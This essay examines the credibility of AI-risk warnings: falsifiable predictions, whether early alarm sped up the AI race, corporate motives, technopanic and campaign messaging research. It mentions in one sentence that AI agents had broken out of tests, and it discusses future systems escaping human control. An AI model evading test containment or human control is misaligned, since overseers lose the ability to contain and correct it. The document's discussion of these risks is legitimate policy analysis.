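OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 damaged the company's credibility because anyone could check it. OpenAI had named a particular model and particular misuses, and after the model was released, people could see that nothing much had happened.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an expert's reasoning about AI is sound. The expert warns that a new chatbot will flood the internet with fake news. If the reasoning is sound, there is an 80% chance that you will see this within a year, and if it isn't, you certainly won't. A year without the flood is therefore five times as likely if the reasoning is unsound, and it should lower your confidence in the expert's reasoning from 50% to 17%.

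Suppose instead that the expert warns that some future system, much more capable than people, could escape human control. Even if the reasoning is sound, the chance of this happening within a year may be only 10%. A quiet year would then be 90% likely if the reasoning is sound and 100% likely if it isn't, so your confidence in the expert should fall only from 50% to 47%.

The second warning is safer for the expert's reputation but harder for other people to test, which is why critics call such warnings unfalsifiable. The best protection is to say which events would count against the warning, and by when. The expert should also state the odds. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years should say at the start that there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe in that time.

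A warning about future AI can still lose credibility if people take it to be about a particular product. The 2023 letter asking for a pause made this more likely by using GPT-4 as its benchmark. Companies have since trained far stronger systems, and humans have not lost control of civilisation. People who remember the letter as a warning about GPT-4 may think that this refutes it. Similarly, when GPT-5 disappointed, officials in Washington treated that one product as if it disproved the whole argument.

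### Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about 2028

In June 2023, about a week after the statement on extinction, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on AI risk, worried that the warnings had been "too successful too soon". He thought AI able to threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away. In that case, he wrote, people in 2028 would see the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. The uproar of 2023 would look silly, like earlier predictions that the world would soon run out of resources. This might happen just as the real danger was beginning, when it would be hardest to get leaders to listen again.

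Because preparing might take decades, he didn't conclude that people should have kept quiet. He wanted them to say openly that nobody knew the date and that it could well be more than a decade off. He also advised them not to gloat about winning the argument, and to work with researchers who study present harms, who were quite likely to look right in five years.

One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the danger was 20 or 30 years away, and that few people would therefore see the warnings as a false alarm. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this a strong counterargument. But another reader expected that if AI became more impressive and useful every year without killing anybody, people would see it as harmless and say that the "doomers" had tried to delay something wonderful.

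So far the first reader has been closer to the truth. Americans were about as concerned in 2026 as in 2023, and AI agents had broken out of tests. But 2028 has not arrived, and the warnings of September 2026 were more specific than those of 2023. Amodei worried about what a swarm of agents could do within 6 to 12 months, and Coxon wrote that his colleagues feared death by the end of the decade. If those dates pass without serious harm, the loss of trust could be larger than the one Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind.

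### Did fear of AI help to create it?

The objection that early alarm sped up the race is the most uncomfortable one for people who warned early, because some of the evidence comes from the founders of companies they now criticise. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI that December.

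In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by getting many people interested, helping DeepMind to find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but the causal claim is believable, because arguing that AGI would be the most powerful invention in history also gives ambitious people a reason to build it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its main purpose, making it the third leading AI company, after DeepMind and OpenAI, to grow out of fear of advanced AI.

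Scott Alexander took up the objection in March 2023, after OpenAI had published its plans for AGI. He compared OpenAI's statement to an oil company promising to take climate change seriously later while it continued to drill. He argued that alignment researchers needed time above all, and that each advance by OpenAI left them with less. He also doubted that a careful company could get far enough ahead to slow down safely when it mattered. DeepMind had once seemed to have such a lead, but OpenAI caught up, and other companies soon had models comparable to OpenAI's.

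Alexander also set out the case for OpenAI. If society encounters AI gradually, it can adapt and learn from mistakes while they still do little harm. If careful people hold back, less careful ones may get there first. And if research stops while computers keep improving, progress may be more sudden when it resumes. He ultimately welcomed OpenAI's statement but wished for firmer commitments.

Anthropic's defence is similar. If powerful AI is coming anyway, it says, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Whether that is true depends on two numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that without a careful company, advanced AI would arrive slowly and carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. A careful company joins the race, and everyone speeds up. Now the risk is 25% if a careless company wins and 15% if the careful one does. If *p* is the chance that the careful company wins, then

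overall risk = 25% − 10% × *p*

The careful company makes the world safer only if *p* is more than one half. If its care would reduce the risk only to 20%, joining the race could never help, because the risk would be unchanged even if the company were certain to win. But if the race was going to happen at full speed anyway, joining it does no harm and may do good.

History gives reason for caution about *p*. OpenAI's founders wanted to be the careful alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they doubted it was careful enough. Each new careful company also became another competitor. But the leading companies have done things that a wholly indifferent company might not have. People at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human preferences, and Anthropic has published alarming test results about its own models. In September 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told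 the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's representatives also told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing.

It is harder to say how much the early warnings sped up the race. The transformer came out of ordinary research at Google, and many people would have wanted to make money from it even if nobody had written about superintelligence. ChatGPT also did more than any warning to start the race, because it drew in users, investors and rivals at once. But the company that released it was founded partly out of fear of advanced AI, so we can't cleanly separate the effect of the product from that of the alarm.

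This is a stronger objection to what some worried people did than to warning the public in general. Few people who now read about extinction in a newspaper could found a laboratory. But governments could found or fund one, and a president who hears that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful may decide to get it before China does.

### Who gains from the warnings?

In September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly warning that their own products could be dangerous. The Associated Press examined what they had to gain and identified two likely motives. Both companies wanted to sell shares to the public, and looking like a cautious leader might help in a nervous stock market. They also wanted to influence the rules before the midterm elections, and to set the terms of their own safety checks while no law set them.

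In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls this "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism that advertises a product's power. On this view, a company that says its software might end the world is also implying that the software is very good. Jones complains that journalists repeat percentages without asking for evidence, and that the public ends up unsure what to believe.

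Jones is right to ask for evidence but goes too far in saying there is none for AI that improves itself, given what METR measured at Anthropic. A predicted loss of control has not happened, but that is weak evidence against predictions about systems that don't exist yet.

A company that profits from sounding alarmed might do so whether or not there is any danger, so its warnings are weaker evidence, though not necessarily false. It is sensible to discount them and look at who else gives the same warning. Wiener and Turing had nothing to sell. Bengio has no AI product that his warnings would advertise, and Coxon gave up his shares. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been asking for regulation for years, well before it planned to sell shares.

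Fear is also a poor way to sell a product, because customers who believe it may escape its makers' control have a reason not to buy it. OpenAI put off its share sale after the alarm of September. The companies may gain more from the particular rules they propose than from fear. The economist Bruce Yandle used American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays to explain how people with different motives can support the same rules. Baptists supported the laws on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal whisky. Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, casting people who sincerely fear extinction as the Baptists and executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers.

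Readers can check a proposal for bootlegging, even without knowing its supporters' motives, by looking at who would gain from it. If a rule imposes the same expensive paperwork on a start-up as on OpenAI, it protects OpenAI. If it applies only to the most powerful models, most of the cost falls on the few companies that can train them. Even then, those companies may gain if they choose the auditors or write the tests.

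### Does fear produce bad rules?

Other critics, without needing to assume that anyone is cynical, describe the reaction to AI as a *technopanic*, a wave of exaggerated fear about a new technology in which frightening stories reinforce one another until lawmakers feel they have to act. The report *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* takes this view. Its strongest point is that the harm done by a bad rule is hard to see. If a chatbot harms someone, the victim is known and the story makes the news, but nobody can identify the patient who died because a law delayed a new medicine.

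Nuclear power is the obvious precedent. The accident at Three Mile Island did almost no harm but helped turn Americans against nuclear energy, and they went on burning coal, which kills many people through air pollution.

People have also been slow to fear things that really were dangerous, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. So public fear and public calm are both unreliable guides to danger, and we can't tell from a list of past panics whether AI is more like comic books, which people feared needlessly, or asbestos.

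American lawmakers have also shown little sign of panic so far, since California settled for a law that mostly requires disclosure. The critics' warning may apply better to the aftermath of a real disaster, when legislators will be in a hurry. That is a reason to work out good rules while people are calm, which requires someone to pay attention before a disaster happens.

### Should campaigners talk about something else?

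If talk of extinction has these drawbacks, people who want stricter rules might do better to talk about jobs and children. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, and they share the worry about catastrophe. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

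An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each of its 15 questions showed four messages, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about existential risk came last overall, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

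This method shows which message people prefer, but not how well any of them works. Even the lowest-ranked message might persuade many people, or the top one hardly anybody. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues' results show how much the wording can matter. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme, and without it people picked the theme's other two messages as best about as often as worst.

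No one actually signed a petition, either. In the accompanying group discussions, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the theme that won the test, may therefore be a poor way to get people to act. Messages about children seem safer, since they did well however Trippenbach and colleagues worded them.

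Trippenbach and colleagues' second piece of evidence is Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the 2023 statement came out but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old in California had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. They admit that searches rise and fall with the news and don't predict lasting activism, and that nobody has tested their three psychological explanations on AI.

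Coxon's post warned of extinction and described nothing in most readers' own lives, yet it had more than 100 million views within a day. So people will listen to such a warning, at least from the right person at the right time. But concern in the polls barely rose that month, and anger about electricity bills had already made politicians receptive. This fits the advice to begin with what people can see. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had just read.

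Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over a concrete harm will lead to rules that also protect against catastrophe. A law passed in response to suicides linked to chatbots might require independent audits and safety tests before release, and regulators could later use the same powers on more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They concede that lawmakers could stop at parental controls.

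Tying concern about future systems to the faults of present products is riskier than it may seem, because the concern may fade when the faults are fixed. A company can and should teach its chatbot to direct suicidal teenagers to a helpline. Parents would then have less to be angry about, but nobody would have learned how to control a more capable machine.
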